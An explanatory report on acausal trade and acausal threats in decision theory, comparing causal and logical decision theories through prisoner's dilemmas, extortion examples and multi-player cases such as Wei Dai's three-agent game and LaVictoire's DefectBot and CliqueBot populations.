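# Acausal trade and acausal threats with more than two agents

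## The two-agent arguments for acausal trade and for refusing threats

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who can neither communicate with nor affect one another. Each agent works out how the others reason, and does something they want because it predicts that they will do the same. In an acausal threat, one agent adopts a policy of harming another unless the other complies. It has a reason to adopt this policy only because the target can predict it.

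The subject belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and aims, and to game theory, which deals with choices whose results depend on what others choose. The two main arguments are that agents who reason alike can cooperate without contact, and that nobody will bother to threaten an agent who predictably never gives in. Writers usually develop both for two agents, although most situations where anyone would want to apply them involve more. A third party here means any agent beyond those two, whether it acts, watches, bears a loss or merely might exist.

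### Cooperating with a copy

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the one-shot version, they play once and never meet again. Each pair of payoffs below lists the first player's payoff and then the second's, and higher is better.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
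| First defects | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the general form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) sets out, a player does best by defecting alone, followed by joint cooperation, joint defection, and cooperating alone. Suppose these outcomes are worth 6, 5, 1 and 0. If the other player cooperates, a defector gets 6 instead of 5. If the other player defects, a defector gets 1 instead of 0. Defecting therefore dominates, meaning that it is better whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which neither player gains by switching alone. So two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 5.

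Now suppose the second player is an exact copy of the first, in another room. An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best causal effects. Nothing the first player does affects the other room, so if she follows CDT, the dominance argument still holds for her and she defects. Her copy reasons the same way and defects too.

The logical decision theories are a family of rules under which an agent chooses as if it were deciding the output of every copy or prediction of its own reasoning. The main members are Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), in which the agent picks the policy that looks best before it has seen any evidence, and functional decision theory (FDT). *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent who plays the dilemma against her psychological twin. She notices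 that her twin is going through the same reasoning as she is, so either both will cooperate or both will defect. In the table above, those outcomes give 5 each and 1 each, so she cooperates.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the players to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each, both show 7336, although neither influences the other. Similarly, the argument doesn't claim that one player's choice causes the other's. Imagining that one calculator shows a different answer while the other stays the same means imagining a broken calculator. They think a CDT agent makes this mistake when she imagines defecting against a copy who still cooperates. They call the relation between the players subjunctive dependence. It also holds between an agent and anyone who predicts her well, since a good predictor has something like a model of her reasoning,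 so the argument isn't limited to literal copies.

Agents who follow evidential decision theory (EDT), the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news, also cooperate with a twin. They don't belong to the family because they act on correlations that their choice does not produce. In one of the paper's examples, a homeowner hears a rumour of termites and then gets a letter from an honest predictor, who wrote to her only if either the house is sound and she will pay $1,000, or the house has termites and she will not pay. An EDT agent pays because paying would be good news about the house. CDT and FDT agents don't pay, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

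The copy need not be exact. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability q, whether the agent cooperates or defects. Cooperating is then worth 5q on average and defecting is worth q + 6(1 − q), or 6 − 5q, so cooperating is better when q is above 0.6. With the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares use ($1,000,000 each if both cooperate, $1,000 each if both defect, $1,001,000 for defecting alone), the threshold falls to 0.5005. A weak correlation is enough when the extra gain from defecting is small compared with the gain from cooperating.

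These arguments assume that each player knows whom it faces. A player who suspects that the other might be, for example, a machine that always defects has to average over the possibilities. The arguments also assume that the choices are correlated because the players reason alike. Finally, they assume that nobody else's choice matters, so a three-player game built on the same payoffs needs its own analysis.

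Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, rejects the argument even for two agents. In his blog post *On Functional Decision Theory*, he holds that the twin should defect. He also objects that, to consider defecting, an agent whose decision rule in fact outputs "cooperate" must suppose that a fixed mathematical function gives an answer it does not give. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from such a supposition, and nobody has a good model of how to reason from it selectively. This does little harm with an exact copy, because the two possible outcomes are clear. It matters much more with agents who are merely similar, because they would need such a model to work out the value of q.

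Schwarz also points out that changing what the players care about can make CDT recommend cooperation. If each counts the other's payoff as much as her own, cooperating yields 10 rather than 6 when the other cooperates and 6 rather than 2 when the other defects, so it dominates. But this is altruism rather than trade, since neither player cooperates because she predicts that the other will.

### Alice, Bob and the button

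This report's standard example of a threat comes from Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob own $10,000 each, care only about money, and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

| | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
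| Threat, and Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Threat, Bob refuses, Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |

Once Bob has refused, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gains her nothing. If she is a CDT agent who is still free to choose, she will not press it, and a Bob who knows this can ignore her threat. The threat therefore requires precommitment, meaning that Alice binds herself in advance to press the button if Bob refuses. If she has done so, refusing is certain to trigger the button, and a CDT Bob pays because he would lose $1,000 by paying and $10,000 by refusing. He pays even if he doubts her resolve, as long as he thinks the chance that she will press is above 10%.

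Let p be the probability that Bob pays if Alice threatens him. She gains $1,000 with probability p and loses $500 with probability 1 − p, so the threat is worth making only if 1000p exceeds 500(1 − p), which means p must be above 1/3. More generally, if r is the ratio of what the threatener stands to gain to what she stands to lose, the threshold is 1/(1 + r). In this example r is 2. If the button destroyed $5,000 of Alice's own money, r would be 0.2 and p would have to be above 5/6. Baumann's companion piece, *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, treats this ratio as one of three numbers that determine whether extortion works.

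Bob can therefore protect himself with a refusal policy, a precommitment never to give in to threats, however much he loses by refusing. If Alice knows that p is zero, a threat would only lose her $500, so she does not make one, and both keep their $10,000. The policy costs Bob nothing, because he never has to act on it. In the acausal form of the argument, Bob does not need to announce the policy, because Alice can work out from the way he reasons that he would refuse.

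FDT leads to much the same conclusion by a slightly different argument. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim wires her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay, so they get blackmailed. An FDT agent refuses, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly does not target her. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from a refuser 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the FDT agent still refuses, even after she receives the demand. Once the error rate passes 0.1%, she pays. For Bob, with $1,000 demanded and $10,000 at stake, the same comparison puts the limit at 10%. An FDT agent therefore refuses only when refusing does better over all the situations in which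 a predictor might place her, which is not quite a refusal policy in the strict sense.

Deterrence of this kind needs several facts about Alice:

- Carrying out the threat costs her something. If the button were free, any chance of payment above zero would make the threat worth trying, and against a certain refuser she would have no reason either way.
- She can predict Bob. If she cannot see his resolve, she has to guess p from what people like him tend to do, and if she guesses above a third she will threaten him. Bob then refuses, as he resolved to, and loses everything.
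- She gains nothing elsewhere by hurting him. If pressing the button brought her $600 from some other source, a refusal would leave her $100 up, and Bob's policy would not deter her at all.

That other source could be reputation or a payment for carrying out the threat. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Stuart Armstrong observes that an extorter with an audience may want to show that he follows through, for reasons unrelated to the person he is threatening.

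The sum with p assumes that Bob's policy is fixed and that Alice responds to it. Baumann warns that even two agents who could simulate each other perfectly would not obviously end up in that position. It is about as plausible that Alice verifiably commits to pressing the button, and that Bob predicts this and gives in. Baumann adds that the worse predictor may even have the advantage, since a good predictor sees the other side's commitments and has to take them as given. The refusal argument works if Bob's commitment is in place when Alice decides, but the payoffs don't guarantee that it will be.

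### Telling a threat from an offer

Bob can follow a policy of refusing threats only if he can recognise them, and he cannot do that from his payoffs for paying and refusing. Baumann notes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, since in both cases two agents settle on a sum that leaves each better off than the worst case.

Now suppose Alice has no button, and a river is about to flood her cellar and Bob's. The water will destroy all of Bob's $10,000 and $500 of Alice's $10,000. Alice owns a pump and Bob has the only fuel, so neither can stop the water alone. Alice offers to bring the pump if Bob brings the fuel and pays her $1,000. If he agrees, she ends with $11,000 and he ends with $9,000. If he refuses, she ends with $9,500 and he ends with nothing. Bob faced exactly these two outcomes when Alice had the button, but here he would be foolish to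 refuse on principle.

The two cases differ in their default outcome, which is what would happen without a threat or offer. With the button, the default is $10,000 each, and paying leaves Bob $1,000 below it. With the flood, the default is $9,500 for Alice and nothing for Bob, and paying leaves him $9,000 above it. Baumann defines a positive-sum trade as one in which the agents change their actions so that both do better than the default. He defines extortion as one agent threatening to push the other below the default unless the other hands something over.

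Legal scholarship has a closely related test. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, argues that a threat of lawful action is unlawfully coercive only when it is contrived, meaning that the threatener would not have taken the action if she had been unable to make the threat. Pressing the button is contrived by this definition, but letting the flood come when the two have no deal to pool pump and fuel is not.

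The default is a claim about something that did not happen, and small changes in the story can change it. Suppose Bob would have supplied the fuel in any case, and Alice would gladly have brought the pump to save her own $500. Without her demand, both would have kept $10,000. Her proposal is now a threat to withhold help that she would otherwise have given, and the payoffs in the flood case are again the same as in the button case. Baumann calls the default vague and suggests reading it as what an agent would do if it simply maximised its own utility. Even on that reading, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency counts as extortion against a pure egoist, whose default is to walk past, yet most people have reason to want such a law. An agent with a refusal policy has to make these judgements case by case, and anyone who wants money from it has a motive to present a threat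 as an offer.

### When the threat has already arrived

By the time Bob reads Alice's demand, the default outcome is no longer available, and he can get only $9,000 or nothing. Schwarz bases his objection on this. He describes a case in which you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you, and you can keep it quiet by paying a blackmailer $1, once. He thinks you should obviously pay. An FDT agent refuses because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed, but Schwarz asks how that is relevant to someone who is already being blackmailed. He rules out two replies. He stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so someone who refuses can still be blackmailed. He also stipulates that you are certain never to face anything similar again, so refusing can't earn you a useful reputation.

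Defenders of FDT reply that one should judge policies, not single acts. Whether the letter comes depends partly on what a person would do on receiving it, so the fair comparison is between being someone who pays and being someone who refuses. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's own rule, the right choice in Schwarz's case depends on how accurate the blackmailer is. Suppose ruin costs $1,000,000. Someone who would pay always gets the letter and loses $1. Someone who would refuse loses $1,000,000 whenever the blackmailer misjudges her. Refusing is better only if that happens less than once in a million times, so an FDT agent would pay any less accurate blackmailer. She therefore accepts ruin to save a dollar only in a situation that she had less than a one-in-a-million chance of meeting. This considerably weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since the unlucky refuser knows that refusing will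 ruin her and refuses anyway.

A commenter on Schwarz's post relays a bolder reply from the forum LessWrong. It says that the person reading the letter should not assume she is the real victim, because she may be the hypothetical figure in the blackmailer's prediction. If that figure refuses, the real person never receives a letter. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. The LessWrong reply has some force if the blackmailer predicts by running a detailed simulation of her victim, but it is hard to see that it has any if she relies on the victim's reputation and her own skill at judging character.

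Schwarz concedes that selfish FDT agents often do better on average than selfish CDT agents, since they face fewer blackmailers. But he prefers to judge a decision theory by how well an agent does across decision problems, regardless of how those problems arose, and denies that average success is the right test. He also says that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises, which seems right. The journal rejected the paper he had refereed. Levinstein and Soares (2020) later set out the same theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in *The Journal of Philosophy*, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

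As with the copy, Schwarz has a way to get the same behaviour from CDT. If Bob has enough pride that he would rather be ruined than submit (in the example, pride worth more than $9,000 to him), refusing is the ordinary CDT choice. Alice predicts that he will refuse, so she leaves him alone.

The two camps disagree only about what to do once the demand has been made. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, a CDT agent who sees a blackmailer coming would pay for a device that bound her to refuse, because binding herself causally affects what the blackmailer predicts. We can therefore calculate whether a precommitment gets the committed agent what it wanted without first settling which decision theory is correct.

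A third party can upset those numbers in several roles:

- an unknown opponent, who may or may not reason as the agent does
- a rival partner, with whom one side could trade instead
- an onlooker, whose opinion gives Alice or Bob something to win or lose outside their own dealings
- a rival threatener, who wants something from Bob that conflicts with what Alice wants
- a paymaster, who covers Alice's loss if she carries out the threat
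- a rival committer, who binds itself before the others do, or at the same moment and incompatibly

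## Prisoner's dilemmas with a third player who always defects

In 2009 Wei Dai described a prisoner's dilemma in which he thought TDT clearly loses and CDT clearly wins. He took the case of two agents who reason alike, added a third player, and left the first two unsure whom they were facing.

### Wei Dai's game

Omega, the usual name in this literature for a powerful and honest figure who sets up thought experiments, has built two AIs that run TDT. One wants as many paperclips as possible and the other wants as many staples, so neither cares how well the other does. You design a third AI, knowing how the first two work, and Omega shows its source code to the first two. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play the dilemma once, without telling either which opponent it faces. The payoffs are the same as before: 5 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 6 for a lone defector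 whose partner gets 0.

Suppose you enter a CDT agent, which always defects in a one-shot dilemma. When Omega picks a TDT agent, its opponent is equally likely to be the other TDT agent, whose choice will match its own, or your entrant. Cooperating therefore yields 2.5 on average (half of 5 plus half of 0), while defecting yields 1 against either opponent, so the TDT agents cooperate. Your entrant can only meet TDT agents, so it gets 6 whenever it plays. If you had entered a third TDT agent, all three would have cooperated and yours would have got 5.

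You therefore do better by entering the CDT agent, whichever decision theory you follow yourself. The TDT agents read your entrant's code before they choose, so your decision affects them causally.

Dai also considered a TDT agent that has to play in person and can rewrite itself beforehand, which Omega's AIs can't do, and concluded that it would turn itself into something that defects. Decision theorists call a rule reflectively consistent if an agent who follows it would want to go on following it, and TDT seemed to fail that test here. Yudkowsky answered that whatever made a TDT agent want to rewrite itself ought simply to make it defect without rewriting. Dai replied that rewriting leaves an agent that looks exactly like one that had followed CDT all along, so the others can't treat it differently. They might still infer that a CDT agent in such a game had probably rewritten itself, in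 which case the disguise would fail.

### How many defectors the cooperators will carry

With these payoffs, a player facing an opponent whose choice is independent of its own gets 1 less by cooperating than by defecting. It gets 5 instead of 6 if the opponent cooperates, and 0 instead of 1 if the opponent defects. Against an opponent who will make the same choice, the player gets 4 more by cooperating, because it gets 5 instead of 1. If s is the share of possible opponents who are correlated with the player in this way, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 4s is greater than 1 − s, or when s is above one fifth.

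The threshold for an imperfect copy was higher, at 0.6, because a copy that fails to match does the opposite of what the player does. It defects on a cooperator and cooperates with a defector, so cooperating with it earns 6 less than defecting. Defecting gains much less against a player that always defects.

Because the threshold is so low, two TDT agents will still cooperate when there are several defectors. The table shows the average payoff per game when Omega picks two players from a larger group.

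| Defecting entrants | Each TDT agent gets | Each entrant gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 4.33 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 3.50 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With four entrants, exactly a fifth of a TDT agent's possible opponents are correlated with it, and it is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. With five entrants, it defects, so no one can free-ride on its cooperation any longer.

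TDT agents tolerate even more defectors when the stakes are higher. With the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares use, cooperating costs $1,000 against an independent opponent and gains $999,000 against a correlated one, so a TDT agent cooperates if more than one in a thousand of its possible opponents is correlated with it. In a large population just above that threshold, TDT agents average barely more than the $1,000 they would get if everyone defected, while defectors average about $2,000. The same payoffs that make it easy for two agents to trade therefore also let defectors easily exploit TDT agents in a large population.

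### Punishing the entrant

Yudkowsky suggested that the TDT agents could resolve to defect whenever someone enters a CDT agent, which would give the designer a reason to enter a TDT agent instead. The policy works if the designer believes the agents will follow it, because a CDT entrant would then get 1 and a TDT entrant would get 5.

If the designer enters a CDT agent anyway, each TDT agent gets 1 instead of 2.5, so it loses 1.5 per game by punishing the entrant and gains nothing in that game. It will punish only if it has committed itself beforehand. Alice was in the same position with her button, and the same calculation applies. Each TDT agent gains 2.5 if the designer gives in (5 instead of 2.5) and loses 1.5 if not, so the policy is worth adopting if the chance that the designer gives in is above 3/8. The threat is contrived by Elhauge's test, since the TDT agents would have cooperated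 with each other if they had been unable to influence the designer.

A designer can answer with a refusal policy. If the TDT agents predict it, they go back to cooperating and he gets his 6. As Yudkowsky noted when he made the suggestion, the outcome depends on which side treats the other's policy as fixed. He listed who acts first in such negotiations as an open problem for his theory.

Deterrence also requires someone who can be deterred, and in one variant there is no designer. Two communities of TDT agents are identical except that a child in one has a mutation that makes it follow CDT. Nobody can tell by looking. Both children go on to play many dilemmas with their neighbours, and the mutant gets 6 each time while its counterpart in the other community gets 5. Threats can't prevent the mutation, and the neighbours can't single out the child who has it. Yudkowsky considered whether TDT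 agents could agree to defect against everyone once the number of defectors passed some level, though he was very unsure. With one mutant in a hundred, this would cut each TDT agent's average payoff from about 4.95 to 1.

Yudkowsky also asked how Omega's two TDT agents came to be there if it is always sensible to enter a CDT agent. Suppose three designers choose separately, and each AI can see the other two's types before it plays but not which of them it is playing against. A designer who expects the other two to enter TDT agents should enter a CDT agent and get 6 rather than 5. If she expects exactly one of them to enter a CDT agent, she should enter a TDT agent and get 2.5, because a second CDT agent would leave the remaining TDT agent with nobody to cooperate with, and everyone would get 1. In one equilibrium, each designer enters a CDT agent a quarter of the time and averages about 3.8,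 although they would each get 5 if all three entered TDT agents.

If the designers themselves reason alike, they will all enter the same kind of agent, and they should choose TDT. Yudkowsky thought this might apply to real AI developers, since any others working on the same problem in distant parts of the universe may reason about it in the same way. But the argument doesn't apply to Dai's game as he set it up, because two of the entries are already fixed.

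### Ninety-nine against one

Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, considered a larger version of the problem, in which 99 agents who follow a logical decision theory (LDT) and one CDT agent play one-shot dilemmas without knowing one another's code. If everyone plays everyone else once, with the payoffs used here, and only the CDT agent defects, it gets 6 in each of its 99 games, or 594 in total. Each LDT agent gets 5 in 98 games and nothing in the other, or 490. If the LDT agents all defected too, they would get 99 each. An LDT agent in the CDT agent's place would get 495.

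Jaime Sevilla Molina, in a comment on Yudkowsky's page, couldn't see how the LDT agents were losing, since they get far more by cooperating than a CDT agent would get in their place by defecting. They fail only if their aim is to finish ahead of the CDT agent, which no fixed strategy could achieve in their position. This argument is correct for the 99 places that the LDT agents occupy. Dai's puzzle is about the hundredth place, where a CDT agent gets 99 more than an LDT agent would.

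Yudkowsky gives two arguments that the tournament doesn't favour CDT. In the first, he imagines an agent called LDT-Prime, whose algorithm differs from the other LDT agents' just enough that its choice is no longer correlated with theirs. It defects and does as well as the CDT agent, and it also does better than CDT on other problems where someone predicts its choice. So the advantage comes from making a choice that isn't correlated with the majority's, which an agent can do without using CDT.

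That seems right, but it raises an awkward question about how different LDT-Prime has to be. If a slight difference in code breaks the correlation, LDT agents built to different designs can't count on one another, and cooperation among them will be rare. If it doesn't, LDT-Prime can't play its role in the argument unless it is so different that it hardly belongs to the family. Dai hoped that the correlation would survive even large differences in code, because otherwise few agents would have anybody to cooperate with. According to *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (2022), whether it does depends on how one formulates the theory. Two realistic FDT agents who are merely similar may defect on each other if each asks what would follow if its own algorithm gave a different output. They cooperate robustly if each instead asks how likely the other is to cooperate, given that it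 cooperates itself. An agent therefore has to know which opponents count as correlated before it can use the one-fifth threshold to judge whether there are enough of them.

Yudkowsky's second argument is that the contest is unfair. Suppose a CDT agent and an LDT agent each find a $20 bill in the street. Two days earlier, Omega bombed an orphanage if the LDT algorithm outputs "pick up the bill" in this situation. The LDT agent leaves the bill, while the CDT agent takes it and remarks that Omega has gone and the money was there for anyone. The CDT agent thinks they both had the same options, but the LDT agent thinks Omega attached a terrible consequence to one algorithm's output and none to the other's. Likewise, an LDT agent in the tournament faces 98 players who will do whatever it does, while a CDT agent in the same place faces 98 players who will cooperate regardless.

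Yudkowsky concedes that this reply weakens his position. Supporters of LDT had claimed that their agents end up richer on every fair problem where CDT agents do, and on other problems too. Even the orphanage case, taken at face value, refutes that claim in its general form, since the case is fair by CDT's standards. He also grants that the tournament looks like a natural situation in which a CDT agent could come out ahead, and it is certainly more natural than the orphanage case. A supporter of LDT who wants to judge decision theories by how well their followers do now needs a definition of fairness that excludes the tournament, and a CDT agent has no reason to accept such a definition. Schwarz rejected that way of judging theories for other reasons, so the example would not weaken his position.

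### Small groups and large ones

LDT-Prime suggests that the CDT agent wins because it belongs to a small group. Yudkowsky said in 2009 that belonging to a small correlated group might help an agent get away with defecting. If 100 players all play one another and the choices of b of them are correlated, each member of that group gains 4 from each of the b − 1 other members by cooperating and loses 1 to each of the 100 − b outsiders. In a group of 20, the gain is 76 and the loss is 80, so members defect, while in a group of 21 the gain is 80 and the loss is 79, so they cooperate. A minority that defects can do very well, but only while it is smaller than about a fifth of the field, because a larger one would give up more among its own members than it took from the rest.

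Dai objected that the case isn't symmetrical. A lone TDT agent playing with two CDT agents gains no advantage from being in the minority, because all three defect and get 1 each. The same calculation explains this. Neither CDT agent regards its choice as settling the other's, so each is a group of one, as is the TDT agent. No group is large enough to cooperate, so there is nobody to exploit.

This explains the result, but it doesn't tell an LDT agent how to get into a small group. An agent can't get into one just by deciding to, because any reasoning that leads it to break away will lead others like it to break away too. Suppose the 100 players are all LDT agents and carry labels that split them into ten groups of ten. Considered alone, each group should defect, because cooperating would gain each member 36 from the rest of the group but lose 90 against outsiders. But all ten groups can reason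 this way, and if they all defect, each player gets 99 over the tournament instead of the 495 they would get if everyone cooperated. Once the groups notice that they are all reasoning in the same way, they are effectively one group of 100 again.

Defecting is more tempting when only one agent has a different label. Suppose 99 of the agents are in blue rooms and one is in a red room. The agent in the red room could defect and collect 594, while the others still have good reason to cooperate among themselves. If it knew from the start that it would be in the red room, it may well defect, and would then do as well as any CDT agent. If it learned its colour later, an updateless agent would choose the policy that looked best beforehand. Defecting only in the red room gives the red agent 594 and the others 490 each, an average of 491.04. Cooperating in every room gives each agent 495, so the updateless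 agent cooperates in the red room as well. A CDT agent in the red room defects and gets 594, because it doesn't consider the colours it might have had.

Another reply compares the CDT agent to someone who knows he can get away with cheating while everyone else believes they can't, which is always a good position to be in, whatever one's decision theory. Dai answered that nobody in his game is mistaken. The TDT agents know that there is a CDT agent among them and know the probability of meeting it. They cooperate because that is still the best they can do.

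### Haggling agents, and why the puzzle stayed open

Dai returned to this game in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), which lists it among several unsolved problems under the name 2TDT-1CDT. In this version, a population of mostly TDT or UDT agents, with a few CDT agents whom nobody can identify, plays one-shot dilemmas in random pairs. The CDT agents do better. This troubled Dai because a main argument for UDT had been that agents who follow other theories would want to become more like UDT agents. A CDT agent in this population wouldn't want to, and would apparently be right. Dai knew of no definitive solution to any problem on the list and called most of them "wide open".

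Vanessa Kosoy, who has developed a theory of learning agents called infra-Bayesianism, disagreed. She described agents that each start by demanding the highest payoff the game could give them, then gradually lower their demands. When a coalition can guarantee its members what they currently demand, it fixes its strategy, and the remaining agents keep lowering their demands until they can do the same.

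On Dai's payoffs, three agents who lower their demands at the same pace settle on cooperation when those demands reach 5. If one of them is far more stubborn, the other two eventually come down to 2.5, which they can guarantee each other by cooperating whatever the third does. The stubborn one then defects and gets 6. So a CDT agent could become a stubborn haggler without losing anything. Kosoy thought this took away what was troubling about the example. She also argued that no decision theory could do best against every opponent. In the game of chicken, two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. Any sane driver will swerve for a rock that can only go straight, so the rock does better against a sane driver than another sane driver would, but that doesn't mean the rock has a better decision theory.

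When Dai asked her to work through the example, Kosoy found she had been wrong to claim that her agents always reach an efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. The claim holds for two sufficiently similar players, but with three or more, several coalitions may be possible, and even identical agents in a symmetrical game can end up with something worse for everyone. In Dai's game, identical hagglers always cooperate, but hagglers who lower their demands at very different speeds may all defect. The fastest lowers its demand to 1, which it can guarantee by itself, and settles on defection before the others are ready to make a deal with it. The second fastest then does the same.

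Kosoy also accepted that agents who can choose how stubborn to be will play chicken with each other. The advantage that the CDT entrant had then goes to whichever agent gives way last. Dai found her account of his game plausible if the mathematics works out, but he doubted that an approach at such an early stage would hold up. He also asked how an agent should choose the initial beliefs that make it stubborn or yielding, and said he would find an arbitrary choice unsatisfying. Kosoy thought the choice was subjective, since different starting beliefs do well in different worlds.

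*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes a more general approach to reflective consistency. It studies when agents keep their properties over time and sketches results for several versions of updateless decision theory. Such results will settle Dai's puzzle only if they cover cases where other agents are correlated with one decision rule but not another, because that difference makes leaving the majority advantageous.

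### Three players who can read each other's code

The TDT agents here would defect if they knew that they were facing a CDT agent, but a free ride is possible even when players know whom they are facing. In 2011 Patrick LaVictoire, who writes on the forum LessWrong as orthonormal, published a game in which every player sees the others' code and the free ride is larger.

Omega repeatedly picks three agents at random from a population, wipes their memories, gives each of them the source code of the other two, and asks each in private whether it cooperates or defects. An agent that cooperates gives 3 children to each of the other two and none to itself. An agent that defects gives 2 children to itself and none to the others. The children follow the same decision theory as their parent and join the population, but the parents don't return. Each agent cares only about how many children it has.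 This is an evolutionary prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as one where players with higher payoffs reproduce faster.

The population consists of TDT agents and DefectBots, which always defect. A TDT agent playing with two other TDT agents gets 6 if they all cooperate and 2 if they all defect, so it cooperates. With one TDT agent and one DefectBot, it gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so it also cooperates. It defects only when both other players are DefectBots.

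| Trio | Each TDT agent gets | Each DefectBot gets |
|---|---|---|
| Three TDT agents | 6 | none present |
| Two TDT agents, one DefectBot | 3 | 8 |
| One TDT agent, two DefectBots | 2 | 2 |
| Three DefectBots | none present | 2 |

The DefectBot in the second row does better than anyone else in the table. The TDT agents know it is a DefectBot, but each makes a single choice that benefits both of the other players or neither, so they can't cooperate with each other without also benefiting the DefectBot. If each could cooperate with one player and defect on the other, the DefectBot would get nothing from them.

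Let x be the share of TDT agents in a large population. A TDT agent is matched with two others of its kind with probability x², exactly one with probability 2x(1 − x), and none with probability (1 − x)². It has 6, 3 and 2 children in these cases, so it averages 2 + 2x + 2x². A DefectBot has 8 children with probability x² and otherwise 2, so it averages 2 + 6x². The averages are equal when x is one half. TDT agents have more children than DefectBots below that share and fewer above it, so the population settles with equal numbers of both.

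At that point every agent averages 3.5 children, compared with 6 in a population of only TDT agents. LaVictoire said that the DefectBots cut the TDT agents' rate of reproduction to less than 30% of what it would be without them, but 3.5 is 58% of 6. His *decision theory paradox answer key* (2011) shows that he counted all the TDT children from one round of Omega's game. That total averages 5.25 in the mixed population and 18 when all three players are TDT agents, which gives 29%. But a game in the mixed population also has, on average, half as many TDT agents. The DefectBots reduce an individual TDT agent's number of children by about 42%.

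The outcome can be much worse with other payoffs. Suppose cooperating gives each of the others 201 children and defecting gives oneself 200. A TDT agent with one other TDT agent and a DefectBot still cooperates, because doing so gains it one extra child, and the DefectBot gets 602. TDT agents now average 200 + 2x + 200x² children and DefectBots 200 + 402x². These are equal when x is 1/101, so the population ends up with a hundred DefectBots for each TDT agent. Everyone then averages about 200.04 children, whereas a population of only TDT agents would average 402.

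In general, if cooperating gives each of the other players g children and defecting gives oneself k, with g larger than k, the TDT agents' share of the population settles at 2(g − k)/(2g − k). This share shrinks as g gets closer to k. But if g falls below k, the TDT agents can do better. Suppose cooperating gives each of the others 1.9 children and defecting gives oneself 2. A TDT agent with only one other TDT agent in its group now gets more by defecting, so it cooperates only when all three are TDT agents, and each then gets 3.8. DefectBots never get more than 2, so the TDT agents take over the population. They then average 3.8 children each, compared with 3.5 when cooperating gave each of the others 3. They do better with the smaller gain because they no longer have a reason to cooperate in groups that include a DefectBot.

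### CliqueBots

LaVictoire then introduced CliqueBots, simple programs that cooperate only if both other players are CliqueBots. Whatever the payoffs, they behave as the TDT agents do when g is 1.9. Three CliqueBots together get 6 each, as three TDT agents do. A DefectBot gets nothing from them. A CliqueBot playing with two TDT agents defects and gets 8, because the TDT agents gain by cooperating with each other and can't do so without benefiting the CliqueBot too.

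If y is now the share of TDT agents and z the share of CliqueBots, a CliqueBot averages 2 + 6y² + 4z² children. A DefectBot averages 2 + 6y², so CliqueBots always average more children than DefectBots. When there are no DefectBots, CliqueBots also average at least 0.875 more children than TDT agents, whatever the mixture of the two. LaVictoire concluded that CliqueBots drive the population shares of both other types towards zero from any starting point.

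TDT agents have the most children in some mixtures of all three types, such as three quarters DefectBots and one quarter TDT agents with hardly any CliqueBots. LaVictoire's answer key describes this region as tiny, but by the formulas here it covers about a fifth of all possible mixtures. The larger size doesn't affect his conclusion about where the population ends up, because CliqueBots keep gaining on DefectBots throughout, but it means TDT agents can have the most children for some time.

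The success of CliqueBots depends partly on which other agents are in the population. Suppose there are two kinds of CliqueBot, each of which recognises only its own kind. If the first kind has share a of the population, its members average 2 + 4a² children and members of the second average 2 + 4(1 − a)², so whichever kind starts out more numerous wins. No single strategy can beat each kind in a population where that kind starts as a large majority. CliqueBots also defect on all other agents that might have cooperated with them, including a TDT agent in a trio with two CliqueBots. LaVictoire granted that in a more varied population this puts them at some disadvantage to TDT agents, which can cooperate with more kinds of agent.

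### What the TDT agents were trying to do

Several readers objected that the TDT agents hadn't lost. LaVictoire had told them to have as many children as possible, and in every trio they did what gave them the most children. He then judged them by their share of the population, which wasn't their goal. One commenter on the answer key called this a case of lost purpose, meaning a gap between an agent's goal and the standard someone else uses to judge whether it has won.

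LaVictoire had intended something like this answer. In *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* (2011), he explains that he made the agents care only about their immediate children but judged them on their long-term success. If they cared about distant descendants, they would cooperate only when both of the other players were TDT agents. They would then crowd out the DefectBots and have at least an even chance against CliqueBots. He adds that this fails if the agents expect the experiment to end soon or care too little about the distant future. And if Omega gave the agents something they valued for its own sake instead of children, defectors could not fill later generations, so the short-sighted policy would also be the best one in the long run.

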